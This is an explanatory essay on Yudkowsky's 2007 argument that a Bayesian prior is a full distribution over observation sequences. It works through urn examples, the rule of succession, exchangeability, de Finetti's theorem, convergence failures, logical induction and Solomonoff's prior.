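# Priors as mathematical objects: Yudkowsky's account of a prior as a complete way of learning

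## Why a starting probability is not a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what a reasoner believes before looking at the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior probability, which is the probability that something is true given that data. Introductory courses tend to present the prior as a single number. For example, before seeing a woman's test result, they use the share of women who have breast cancer as the probability that she has it.

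In "Priors as Mathematical Objects", posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 12 April 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a prior is a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations, not a single starting probability. Because it assigns a probability to every sequence the reasoner might observe, it determines how the reasoner will respond to any of them. A summary included in a later repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Priors as Mathematical Objects* (Tyrrell_McAllister, 2011), likens a prior to a giant look-up table. Yudkowsky's post was a follow-up to "Inductive Bias", published on 8 April, which discussed the assumptions that any learner must add to its data before the data can support a prediction.

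For a hypothesis H and data D, Bayes' rule is

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the data, P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses. In the discussion that followed the post, people argued about what goes into the rule and how much of that the word "prior" should cover, but nobody disputed the rule itself.

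### Three urns with the same starting probability

Yudkowsky's example is an urn of ten balls, some red and some white. Someone draws the balls one at a time and does not put them back. The person drawing might know any of three things about how the balls got there:

- **The five-five urn.** It holds exactly five red balls and five white ones.
- **The unknown-rate urn.** Someone picked a number between 0 and 1 at random, with every value equally likely, and made each ball red with that probability. The person drawing does not know the number.
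- **The coin-toss urn.** Each ball had a 1/2 chance of being red, independently of all the others.

Each piece of knowledge leads to a learning rule, a procedure that takes the observations so far and returns a probability for the next one. If R red balls and W white balls have been seen so far, the chance that the next ball from the five-five urn is red is (5−R)/(10−R−W), the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. For the coin-toss urn, the chance is always 1/2.

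In the unknown-rate urn, if the hidden rate is p, a particular run of R reds and W whites has probability p^R × (1−p)^W. All the rates were equally likely at the start, so after seeing the run the reasoner weights each rate in proportion to that probability and takes the average, which is (R+1)/(R+W+2). This formula is Pierre-Simon Laplace's "rule of succession".

Before the first draw, the chance that the fourth ball will be red is 50% for all three urns. If the first three balls come out red, the three probabilities diverge. The chance that the fourth is red drops to 2/7 for the five-five urn, since only two of the seven remaining balls are red. It rises to 4/5 for the unknown-rate urn, because three reds in a row suggest a high rate. It stays at 1/2 for the coin-toss urn.

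The table below shows how such different rules can give the same starting probability. Each cell gives the chance of seeing that many reds in the first three draws, followed by the chance that the next ball is then red.

| Reds in the first three draws | Five-five urn | Unknown-rate urn | Coin-toss urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12, then 5/7 | 1/4, then 1/5 | 1/8, then 1/2 |
| 1 | 5/12, then 4/7 | 1/4, then 2/5 | 3/8, then 1/2 |
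| 2 | 5/12, then 3/7 | 1/4, then 3/5 | 3/8, then 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/12, then 2/7 | 1/4, then 4/5 | 1/8, then 1/2 |
| Fourth ball red, averaged over all rows | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The bottom row is a marginal probability, which is the probability of one event, found by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences in which it occurs. The probability of a whole sequence is a joint probability, and this can differ greatly between the urns. Five reds in a row has probability 1/252 for the five-five urn, 1/32 for the coin-toss urn and 1/6 for the unknown-rate urn. Adding up the probabilities loses these differences, so many different joint distributions can have the same marginal of 50%.

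So the three reasoners must have started with more than a probability of 50%, because they applied the same rule to the same data and reached different conclusions. Yudkowsky calls 0.5 the reasoner's initial probability estimate, not a prior. The prior is the full distribution over sequences, which differs from urn to urn.

One reader, Hal, was puzzled that Bayesians could learn in different ways when Bayes' rule is fixed. Yudkowsky replied that updating by the rule guarantees a kind of consistency but not correctness. All three urn reasoners follow the rule exactly, but the joint probabilities they start with determine which way their forecasts move, and whether they move at all. In the coin-toss urn, the forecast stays the same. Yudkowsky notes in *Inductive prior* that, with the equivalent belief about a coin, the forecast for the next toss would still be 50% after thirty heads in a row.

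Yudkowsky's later encyclopedia entry, *Prior*, makes the same distinction without the urn. He compares a prior probability to a guess about whether it is cloudy, made before looking out of the window. A prior in the fuller sense would also determine how likely you would think another sunrise was after watching the Sun rise on 999 consecutive days. Depending on the prior, the answer could be 1000/1001 (as the rule of succession gives), 1/2, or 999,999/1,000,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors*, points out that what a rational agent should believe before any evidence also determines what the agent should conclude at any later time. For example, on some priors, all the evidence that a normal person has now would strongly indicate that John McCain won the 2008 US presidential election.

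### Jaynes's prior information

Yudkowsky took the broader notion from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* writes Bayes' rule with an extra symbol:

P(H | D, X) = P(H | X) × P(D | H, X) / P(D | X)

X is what Jaynes called prior information, which is everything the reasoner knows or assumes apart from the data now under study. It appears in every term because for Jaynes no probability is absolute. "Prior" need not mean earlier in time. Jaynes called the division of the evidence into data and prior information "an arbitrary choice made by us, only for our convenience".

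In this notation, the urn puzzle is that P(fourth ball red | X) is 1/2 for three different values of X. Jaynes called that 1/2 a prior probability, so the objection is only to treating it as a substitute for X.

Medical testing shows why the difference matters in practice. Yudkowsky works through the standard problem in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*. In it, 1% of women who come for routine screening have breast cancer, and a mammogram comes back positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Of 10,000 women, then, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. About 950 of the other 9,900 also test positive. Of the roughly 1,030 women who test positive, 80 have cancer, so a woman with a positive result has about a 7.8% chance of having it.

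The 1% that most textbooks would call the prior does not by itself determine what a positive test means. Suppose a second doctor accepts the 1%, and agrees that 80% of women with cancer test positive, but thinks that half of all healthy women do too. Among 10,000 women, this doctor would expect positive results from 80 with cancer and 4,950 without, so a positive result would mean about a 1.6% chance of cancer. Yudkowsky's tutorial gives two extreme cases. If the false-positive rate is one in a million, a positive result means a 99.988% chance of cancer. If it is 80%, the chance stays at 1% and the test is worthless, because healthy and sick women test positive equally often.

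All of these doctors have the same starting probability, but they differ in their beliefs about how the test behaves. They also held those beliefs before seeing the patient's result, and the beliefs belong to Jaynes's X as much as the 1% does. The tutorial is inconsistent about this, calling the 1% "the prior probability" and then calling all three numbers together "the priors".

### The arguments over the word

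The post drew objections to its terminology almost at once. One came from a commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Andrew, probably Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University. The exchange never gives a surname, but *misc meta*, a housekeeping post on the same blog, lists Gelman among the eight people who had made ten or more contributions. Andrew agreed that 0.5 is a prior probability for one draw and not for the series of ten, but he wrote that statisticians would typically call Yudkowsky's object a "model". They divide the model into a likelihood, a prior and sometimes a hyperprior (a prior on the settings of the prior), and the line between these parts is not clear.

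Yudkowsky conceded that statisticians might well call a prior in this sense a "model", but he answered that Jaynes would have said "prior information". One reason to prefer Jaynes's term is that people can sensibly ask which of several models is better, but it makes no sense to choose between prior informations, because prior information is everything a reasoner starts out with.

Statisticians still follow Andrew's usage. *A data model is not just a "likelihood"* (Aki, 2026) defines a Bayesian model as the joint distribution of the data y and the parameters θ, which usually splits into a data model, p(y | θ), and a prior, p(θ). For the unknown-rate urn, θ is the hidden rate. The statistician's prior is the flat distribution over rates from 0 to 1, and under the data model each ball is red with probability θ. Yudkowsky's prior is instead p(y), the distribution over sequences that remains after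 averaging over θ, which statisticians call the prior predictive distribution.

Andrew's remark about the unclear line concerns more than terminology, as the third urn in "Inductive Bias" illustrates. A monkey tosses ten balls into the urn, each red with probability 1/4, and the first three drawn are red. Yudkowsky first describes a long way to find the probability that the next is red. Itассigns a prior probability to each possible number of red balls, from zero to ten, calculates how likely three reds would be in each case, applies Bayes' rule, and averages. The answer is 1/4. A shorter method gets there directly, because the monkey tossed in each ball independently and so the first three give no information about the fourth. The long method has a prior over an unknown parameter, the urn's contents, while the short method has no unknown parameter and so nothing that a statistician would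 call a prior. Yet the two methods give identical probabilities for every sequence of draws. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) later made a related point in the title of a paper, *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*.

Statisticians and Yudkowsky still differ in their attitude to priors. A statistician can adopt a model that nobody believes. Someone using a scale accurate to 0.1 kg might give a person's weight a prior with a spread of 10,000 kg, because the measurement will far outweigh the prior anyway, and might discard the whole model if it fits badly. Yudkowsky's prior is meant to contain everything the reasoner considers possible, including the ways a favourite model could fail, so there is no model outside it to switch to.

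The other quarrel was about the phrase "updating a prior". It began under "Inductive Bias", where a commenter named Barkley reported from a conference that people are often slow to update their priors. "Priors don't update," Yudkowsky answered. "That's why they're called 'priors'." Evidence changes the posterior probability of particular events but not the distribution over sequences, because that distribution already contains the reasoner's response to every possible run of evidence. Barkley accepted the correction and soon passed it on to others. Another commenter objected that almost all of the literature uses "updating a prior" for the kind of step-by-step learning that Yudkowsky describes.

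Both sides describe the same arithmetic. In the step-by-step description of the unknown-rate urn, the reasoner starts with a flat curve over the rate p, replaces it with 2p after one red, 3p² after two and 4p³ after three, and treats each new curve as the prior for the next draw. The average rate under the last curve is 4/5. In Yudkowsky's description, the reasoner keeps one distribution over sequences throughout and uses it to calculate the probability of another red among sequences that begin with three reds. That also gives 4/5. LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the post, has a wiki entry that calls talk of updating one's priors technically incorrect but often a convenient shorthand, which seems fair. However, someone who says "my prior is now 80%" has reported only one marginal probability, and a listener cannot tell from it how another red ball would change that probability.

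Barkley's last objection was that learning may go wrong for a while but, outside some unusual mathematical conditions, will eventually head towards the correct answer. He attributed this to Bayes' theorem, but it follows from separate convergence results, which have their own conditions, and not from the theorem alone. Yudkowsky replied that Barkley seemed to be treating likelihoods as fixed and common to everyone. If people also disagree about likelihoods, their beliefs may fail to converge.

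Suppose a patient could repeat the mammogram, with independent errors each time, and kept testing positive. A doctor who believes the false-positive rate is 9.6% would raise the probability of cancer from 1% to 7.8%, then to 41%, then to 85%. A doctor who believes that healthy women test positive 80% of the time would still be at 1% after a hundred positives. The second doctor could discover the mistake by following up patients whose diagnosis later became certain, but only if that doctor had initially given some probability to a false-positive rate below 80%.

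## Turning a learning rule into a prior and back

The rules for the three urns are short enough to write as computer programs. But the formulas of probability theory operate on probabilities, not programs, so Yudkowsky's post shows how to convert a program into a probability distribution.

### From the rule to a table

To find the probability of a whole sequence, such as red, white, white, red, red (RWWRR), you ask the rule about each ball in turn, given the balls before it, and multiply the answers. Where the ball is white, you use one minus the chance of red. For the unknown-rate urn, which follows the rule of succession, the calculation goes like this:

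| Balls so far | Next ball | Probability of that ball | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | R | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| R | W | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| RW | W | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| RWW | R | 2/5 | 1/30 |
| RWWR | R | 1/2 | 1/60 |

For the five-five urn, the same sequence has probability 5/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 5/126, or about 4%. For the coin-toss urn, the probability is 1/32, or about 3%. For the unknown-rate urn, it is less than 2%, because lopsided sequences are more likely there.

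Under the rule of succession, the probability of five reds in a row is 1/6. One reply on the post mistakenly gives it as 0.031, which is about 1/32, the probability for the coin-toss urn.

Ten balls can come out in 2^10 = 1,024 sequences of red and white. If you repeat the multiplication for each sequence, you get a table of probabilities that add up to 1. For the coin-toss urn, every entry is 1/1,024. For the five-five urn, the 252 sequences with five reds have probability 1/252 each, and the other 772 have probability zero. For the unknown-rate urn, the entries range from 1/11 for ten reds down to 1/2,772 for each sequence with five of each colour.

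Nobody would write out the table in practice, as Yudkowsky says, because the program is much more compact. For a hundred balls, the table would need about 10^30 entries. But the table is an ordinary probability distribution, so all of probability theory applies to it.

### From the table back to the rule

You recover the rule by adding up entries and dividing. Suppose the first two balls were white and you want the chance that the third is red. The 128 entries that begin with WWR add up to P(WWR), and the 256 that begin with WW add up to P(WW). For the unknown-rate urn, these sums are 1/12 and 1/3, so the chance is 1/12 divided by 1/3, or 1/4. The rule of succession gives the same answer, (0+1)/(0+2+2) = 1/4.

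Both conversions rest on the chain rule of probability. For any observations x₁ to xₙ,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The factors on the right are the probabilities given by the learning rule, and the left side is an entry in the table. Each factor is also a ratio of two joint probabilities, such as P(WWR)/P(WW), so dividing joint probabilities recovers the learning rule.

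A learning rule and a prior take the same number of independent values to specify. For ten draws, the rule needs one answer for the first ball, two for the second (one for each colour the first might have been), four for the third, and so on up to 512 for the tenth, which makes 1,023 in total. The prior's table has 1,024 entries, but they must add up to 1, so the first 1,023 determine the last.

The formula and the table agree except after sequences that have probability zero. After six reds, the formula for the five-five urn gives (5−6)/(10−6), or −1/4, and the table gives zero divided by zero. Neither is a valid probability, because someone certain that the urn held five reds had ruled out seeing six.

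Even a learning rule that isn't sensible can be converted into a valid distribution, as long as its answers are between 0 and 1. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends this to sequences that never end. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, use the theorem to justify building Bayesian models directly from forecasting rules, without first choosing a parameter and a distribution for it. *Bayesian predictive inference without a prior* (2021) takes the same approach. "Prior" in that title means a distribution over a parameter, and the forecasting rule still determines a prior in Yudkowsky's sense.

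### When the order does not matter

Most of the table is redundant for these three urns. Under the rule of succession, RRRWW has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/60, the same as RWWRR. The factors differ, but the product depends only on how many balls of each colour are drawn. Statisticians call a distribution exchangeable if reordering a sequence never changes its probability.

One commenter pointed out that ten numbers could therefore replace the 1,024. You need only the probability of each possible starting number of red balls in the urn, from zero to ten. There are eleven of these probabilities, but they add up to 1, so ten of them determine the last. The probability of a particular sequence is the probability of its number of reds divided by the number of ways to arrange them. For example, RWRWWRWRWW has four reds, which can be arranged in 210 ways. In the unknown-rate urn,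 each number of reds from zero to ten has probability 1/11, so this sequence has probability 1/2,310.

The shortcut assumes that the person drawing picks balls blindly. If someone had put all the red balls on top, the order would matter and the ten numbers would not be enough.

A rule can ignore the order of past balls and still fail to be exchangeable. A reader who posted Python code for the conversion included an example, a contrary rule that uses the rule of succession's chance of red as its chance of white. After one red, the chance of another is then 1/3 instead of 2/3. This rule depends only on the counts, but it gives RRW a probability of 1/8 and RWR a probability of 1/6. Fortini and Petrone set out the two conditions a rule must meet to be exchangeable. The order of past observations must not affect the forecast, and at every stage the next two observations must be as probable in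 one order as in the other. The contrary rule fails the second.

Exchangeability also connects Yudkowsky's sense of "prior" to the statistician's. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1929 that any infinite exchangeable sequence of two colours has the same probabilities as one made by picking a hidden rate p at random and then making each ball red with probability p, independently of the others. The distribution of p is the statistician's prior. In the unknown-rate urn, that distribution is flat, and averaging p³(1−p)² over all rates from 0 to 1 again gives 1/60 for RWWRR.

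The theorem does not require anyone to have picked a rate. Fortini and Petrone give the example of an urn whose contents are fixed but unknown. The hidden rate describes what the person drawing knows, not how the urn was filled.

De Finetti's theorem can fail for finite sequences, and it fails for the five-five urn. The urn's chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9. If the balls came from a hidden rate p that averaged 1/2, the chance would be the average of p², which is at least 1/4, the square of the average. So no distribution of hidden rates can reproduce the five-five urn. *Convex geometry of finite exchangeable laws and de Finetti style representation* (2021) explains that every exchangeable distribution over a finite sequence is a mixture of urns with known contents. Each distribution has only one such mixture, and the ten numbers are its weights.

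De Finetti's version still holds approximately, and *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) traces the error to the difference between drawing with and without replacement. According to *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025), Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1980 that this difference grows roughly in proportion to the share of the urn drawn. With 500 balls of each colour, the chance of drawing two reds in two draws is 24.97% without replacement and 25% with it.

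### Mixing the three urns

Suppose you think you are equally likely to have any of the three urns. A program for this looks awkward to write, because it has to track how plausible each urn is as well as what each urn predicts. With distributions, you multiply every entry in the three tables by 1/3 and add the tables together. The result is another valid distribution, which you can turn back into a learning rule by dividing sums as before.

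Three reds in a row have probability 1/12 for the five-five urn, 1/4 for the unknown-rate urn and 1/8 for the coin-toss urn. These are in the ratio 2 : 6 : 3, so after three reds the weights are 2/11, 6/11 and 3/11. The chance that the fourth ball is red is

2/11 × 2/7 + 6/11 × 4/5 + 3/11 × 1/2 = 481/770

or about 62%. Averaging the three forecasts with the original weights of 1/3 would give only 53%. That would be a mistake, because it ignores what the three reds reveal about which urn you have. Averaging the tables avoids it, since each urn's probability for the balls already drawn is part of the sum.

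The table below follows a longer run of reds, with figures rounded to the nearest percent.

| Reds in a row | Five-five urn | Unknown-rate urn | Coin-toss urn | Chance next is red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 54% |
| 2 | 28% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 3 | 18% | 55% | 27% | 62% |
| 4 | 8% | 70% | 22% | 71% |
| 5 | 2% | 83% | 15% | 79% |
| 6 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 84% |

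The first red doesn't change the weights, because it had a 50% chance under all three urns. The sixth red rules out the five-five urn, which held only five reds. This requires no separate step, because that urn's table has a zero for every sequence that begins with six reds and so adds nothing to the sums.

One reader of the post asked how to turn the mixed distribution back into a program, which Yudkowsky had said was not difficult. The program can store three running products, one for each urn, instead of the 1,024 entries. After each draw, it multiplies each product by the probability of drawing that color from the corresponding urn. To find the probability that the next ball is red, it calculates what the sum of the products would be if the ball were red and divides that by the current sum.

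In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane used a mixture to fix a weakness in the rule of succession. Under that rule, an endless series of red balls has probability zero however many reds you have seen. After ten reds, the chance that the next eleven are all red is 1/2. Haldane gave half the weight to the hypothesis that every ball is red and half to a hidden rate with a flat distribution. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) work through the consequences in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. With this mixture, the chance of eleven more reds after the first ten rises to 23/24.

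If one part of a mixture is right, the mixture predicts nearly as well as that part alone. The three-urn mixture gives every sequence at least a third of the probability that the correct urn gives it. The same reasoning applies to much larger mixtures, including the mixture over all computer programs.

### Changing your mind without new data

In the comments on "Inductive Bias", Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that even an AI's ability to rewrite its own source code is "simply folded into an inductive prior over sequences of observations". On this view, the prior already includes learning how to learn.

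The chain rule shows why this is plausible. Imagine a program that always answers 1/2 until it sees three reds in a row, and then rewrites itself to use the rule of succession. It gives RRRR a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 4/5 = 1/10. You can work out every other sequence in the same way, and the results still add up to 1. A single distribution covers the program before and after the rewrite. (It is not exchangeable: RRRW has probability 1/40 and WRRR has 1/16.)

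This works because the program's forecast depends only on the balls it has seen. But people also change their minds by thinking. Suppose a computer filled the urn using the digits of pi from the 87,653rd onward, with red balls for odd digits and white balls for even ones, and the balls come out in that order. Someone who knows this but has not calculated the digits might reasonably say there is a 50% chance that the first ball is red. After an hour's calculation, the same person would say 0% or 100%. Nobody has drawn a ball in the meantime, so the table can hold only one of the two answers.

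Probability theory requires a reasoner to be certain of mathematical truths from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. A true mathematical statement follows from anything, so if the claim about pi is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. A perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

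Demski (2020), in *Radical Probabilism*, argues that rational changes of belief need not follow Bayes' rule. The name comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who rejected the assumption that people learn only by becoming certain of some observation. If you glimpse a ball in poor light and become 80% sure that it is red, Jeffrey's rule averages the forecasts you would make after a red and after a white, with weights of 80% and 20%. For the first ball from the unknown-rate urn, that gives 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3, or a 60% chance that the next is red. Jeffrey also allowed changes that follow no formula fixed in advance, and Demski accepts these mainly because people reach better conclusions when they think for longer.

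The standard argument against such freedom is that if you plan to depart from Bayes' rule, a bookmaker can offer you a series of bets that each look fair to you but together guarantee a loss. Demski replies that this assumes the bookmaker knows how you will change your mind, which even you may not know when the change comes from a calculation you have not finished. Some constraints remain. For instance, your probability today must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have tomorrow, or a bookmaker could profit from the difference.

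Demski also objects that a fixed prior can leave a reasoner stuck. Suppose you are sure that a coin lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and you think the two equally likely, but the coin is fair. Whenever the counts of heads and tails are equal, you give each hypothesis 50%, and the next toss moves you to 1/3 for one and 2/3 for the other. A fair coin keeps returning to equal counts, so your beliefs never settle. A Bayesian can answer that the prior should have included a fair coin. Demski's imagined opponent then offers a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times and so on, for which the rule of succession also fails. Demski is unsure whether the Bayesian could always patch the prior.

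Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm for reasoning about unproved statements, which treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A separate process slowly proves theorems. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give about 10% to the claim that a particular one of them is a 7, long before it can calculate that digit. The researchers call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently.

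The best reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is that a prior describes an ideal reasoner, not how a real one works. An ideal reasoner sees every consequence of its beliefs at once, so it has nothing to work out. The person calculating pi already has beliefs that determine the colour of the ball, but still has to work out what they imply. This fits the 2007 post, which offers the table as a way to think about a learning program, not to build one.

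The reply works for the definition, but it weakens the claim about self-modifying AI, since any real AI needs time to calculate. Suppose someone draws a ball from the pi urn every hour while a machine works on the digits, and by the tenth draw the machine has found that the tenth digit is odd. Its ten forecasts, each made just before a draw, still multiply into a valid distribution. That distribution makes the tenth ball certain to be red from the beginning, although the machine's forecast for that ball at the beginning would have been 50%. The table includes only the forecast made just before each draw and omits the earlier ones. Demski makes a similar point about theorem provers. One that finishes each proof just before the answer arrives would look perfect on forecasts of the next observation, even though it had no useful forecast before then.

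Logical induction gives the ideal some support. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the algorithm's probabilities converge to a single coherent distribution in which every theorem has probability 1. Coherence is guaranteed only in the limit of infinite time, so the probabilities may still contradict one another on any particular day.

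## Choosing a prior that can learn

Any table of probabilities that add up to 1 is a prior in Yudkowsky's sense, but most are useless for learning. With some, evidence never changes the predictions, and with others it changes them in the wrong direction. A prior helps only if it gives extra probability to the kinds of sequence that occur.

### Priors that learn nothing or learn backwards

The coin-toss urn has a maximum-entropy prior, which gives every sequence of balls the same probability. Whatever balls you have seen so far, red comes next in half of the sequences that begin that way, so the forecast stays at 1/2. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, credits George Boole with noticing in 1854 that such a prior cannot learn.

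Yudkowsky wrote in "Inductive Bias" that someone with a maximum-entropy prior would never learn anything. He meant a prior that gives every sequence of observations the same probability. This puzzled some readers, one of whom objected that a uniform prior does change with evidence. That is true of a uniform prior over a parameter, such as the hidden rate of red balls. For two balls, equal weight on every sequence gives two reds a probability of 1/4, while equal weight on every rate gives 1/3. This extra probability for repeated colours lets the reasoner learn from the first ball. The same reader thought that ten reds in a row should at least favour the hypothesis that nearly every ball is red. That happens only if the prior gives that hypothesis some weight of its own, and such a prior would no longer treat all sequences equally.

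The contrary rule from the comments on Yudkowsky's post gives red a chance of (W+1)/(R+W+2), which reverses the rule of succession. After ten reds, it gives another red a chance of 1/12. The table compares the three priors on two sequences of five balls.

| Prior | RRRRR | RWRWR |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession | 1/6 | 1/60 |
| Maximum entropy | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Reversed rule | 1/720 | 1/20 |

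The reversed rule does worst on the run of reds and best on the alternating sequence. No prior can do best on every sequence, because the probabilities of the 32 possible sequences of five balls must add up to 1, so they average 1/32 under any prior. A prior that beats maximum entropy on some sequences must therefore do worse on others.

In the comments, Yudkowsky said that the optimal prior would give probability 1 to the sequence that is about to occur. A reasoner with that prior would have nothing left to learn. He compared a more realistic prior to a camera and the observations to light. Nearly all the information in the picture comes from the light, but a rock exposed to the same light produces no picture.

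It is hard to say what makes the reversed rule irrational, because someone can reach it by the same even-handed reasoning that leads to the rule of succession. Neth illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose every emerald is either green or blue, and call an emerald "grue" if it is green and the first one observed, or blue and observed later. Someone who knows nothing about emeralds might give equal weight to every possible number of green ones, which leads to the rule of succession. Someone else might give equal weight to every possible number of grue ones. For two emeralds, that gives green-green a probability of 1/6 and green-blue 1/3, exactly as the reversed rule does, so the second person learns in the opposite direction from the first.

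With three emeralds, the grue-based prior is no longer exchangeable. It gives green-blue-blue a probability of 1/4 and blue-blue-green only 1/12. You could exclude it by insisting that the order of green and blue should not matter. But someone who thinks in terms of grue could insist that the order of grue and bleen should not matter, which would exclude the rule of succession. Neth's best reply is that the order of green and blue is irrelevant if you pick emeralds at random and their colours do not depend on when you look. That is a good reason, but it relies on knowledge of emeralds and how you sample them, which Jaynes would have counted as prior information.

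### Whether evidence corrects a bad prior

The choice of prior matters because some mistakes can't be corrected by any amount of data. The simplest case is a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by the likelihood, so the posterior probability is also zero whatever the data. Belot, in *Objectivity and Bias*, gives the example of someone who is certain that a coin is fair and so remains certain however many heads come up.

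A very small probability behaves differently. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that a coin is a trick coin that always lands heads, and that otherwise it is fair. Each head doubles the odds that it is the trick coin. After 20 heads in a row, the odds are about even, and after 30, the probability that it is the trick coin is about 99.9%.

Barkley, the commenter who had spoken of people updating their priors, raised a subtler exception. He cited the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman for cases in which a Bayesian keeps cycling and never settles on the truth. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that when there are finitely many outcomes, as with a coin or an ordinary die, beliefs converge on the truth as long as the prior does not exclude it. With infinitely many outcomes, they may not. In 1963, Freedman constructed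 a prior for a die with infinitely many faces that gave some probability to every region, however small, around the true distribution. Someone using it would still become more and more certain of a different distribution as the rolls accumulated.

This is compatible with an earlier theorem by Joseph Doob, though the two seem to conflict. Doob proved that Bayesians can be sure, according to their own priors, that their beliefs will converge on the truth. Convergence can still fail for distributions to which the prior gives a total probability of zero, and the true distribution may be one of them.

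Some Bayesians answered that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's, so Diaconis and Freedman looked at priors that statisticians had proposed for real work. In one example, you measure a quantity many times without knowing how the errors are distributed. You use a bell-shaped prior for the quantity and a standard prior, called a Dirichlet prior, for the errors. For some error distributions with three peaks, your estimate ends up near one of two wrong values, each about equally likely. The true value lies midway between them, and a simple average of the measurements would have found it.

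*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) describes a more ordinary mistake, which Linero found while reviewing someone else's work. An analyst wants to estimate the shape of a distribution and has an initial guess. A number α sets how many observations the guess is worth, and the analyst learns α from the data too. Under the model, repeated values are likely unless α is large, but exact measurements of a continuous quantity never repeat. Each new measurement therefore counts as evidence for trusting the guess more.

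The result depends on how much prior probability the analyst gives to very large values of α. If that probability falls off quickly enough, the estimate converges on the truth. If it falls off very slowly, the estimate converges on the initial guess, regardless of the data. An exponential prior of rate 1 falls between these cases, and the estimate keeps about 32% of its weight on the initial guess even with unlimited data.

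Yudkowsky told Barkley that he had not read the paper and was an "infinite set atheist". He added that a poor prior can easily fail to learn, or can "anti-learn", if reality follows one of the sequences the prior treats as implausible. If the world offers only finitely many possible observations, Diaconis and Freedman's convergence result applies, but it doesn't limit how long convergence takes. Barkley replied that with a large but finite number of possibilities, a reasoner could still go a very long time without converging much. In practice, then, Yudkowsky's point about poor priors matters more than his rejection of infinite sets, and Barkley's examples support it.

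### The Solomonoff prior

None of the three priors in the table can learn the alternating sequence RWRWRW… The reversed rule did best on it, but only because it expects the colours to balance out. Both it and the rule of succession look only at how many balls of each colour have appeared, and they return to 1/2 whenever the counts are level. You could add the alternating pattern to a mixture, and then add every other pattern you thought of. In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of every pattern that a computer program can produce. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out the construction:

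1. Write the observations as a string of bits, such as 1 for red and 0 for white.
2. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Programs are also strings of bits, and the computer prints its output bit by bit without erasing anything.
3. Give a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit.
4. To find the probability of a string x, add up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with x. If a program already prints x, do not also count longer versions of it with extra bits on the end.

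In symbols,

P(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

To predict the next bit, you divide sums as with the urns. The chance of a 1 after x is P(x1)/P(x).

A toy version with two programs shows how this prior learns. Suppose a 20-bit program prints RWRWRW… forever. Another program uses 5 bits for the instruction "copy what follows" and one bit for each ball, so it can print any sequence. For an alternating run of n balls, the pattern program has weight 2^(−20) and the copying program has weight 2^(−5−n). After 10 balls, the copying program has 32 times the weight of the pattern program, and the chance that the next ball continues the pattern is about 52%. After 15 balls, the weights are equal and the chance is 75%. After 20 balls, it is about 98%.

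The real prior includes infinitely many programs, but the same reasoning limits its mistakes. The pattern program alone guarantees the alternating sequence a probability of at least 2^(−20), however long it runs. Each time the prior gives the correct next ball a chance of 1/2 or less, the probability of the sequence falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 20 times. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes a similar result that Solomonoff later proved for sources that involve chance. If some program can calculate the true probabilities, the total squared difference between them and Solomonoff's forecasts is finite, with a limit set by the complexity of the source.

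The sum needs one adjustment before it is a prior in the full sense. Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more, so the probabilities of the two strings that extend the current one by a bit can add up to less than the probability of the current string, and they have to be rescaled to make up the difference.

Yudkowsky's 2007 post does not mention Solomonoff, but his later *Inductive prior* lists Solomonoff's prior and the rule of succession as priors that can learn. He described Solomonoff's prior as far more powerful but "entirely unimplementable on physically possible hardware".

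### No computer can calculate it

Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs will eventually print the data, and no general method can determine whether a running program will ever print anything more. People usually approximate the sum instead, for example by stopping the search after a fixed time. Solomonoff thought the ideal was still useful as a "gold standard" for judging practical methods.

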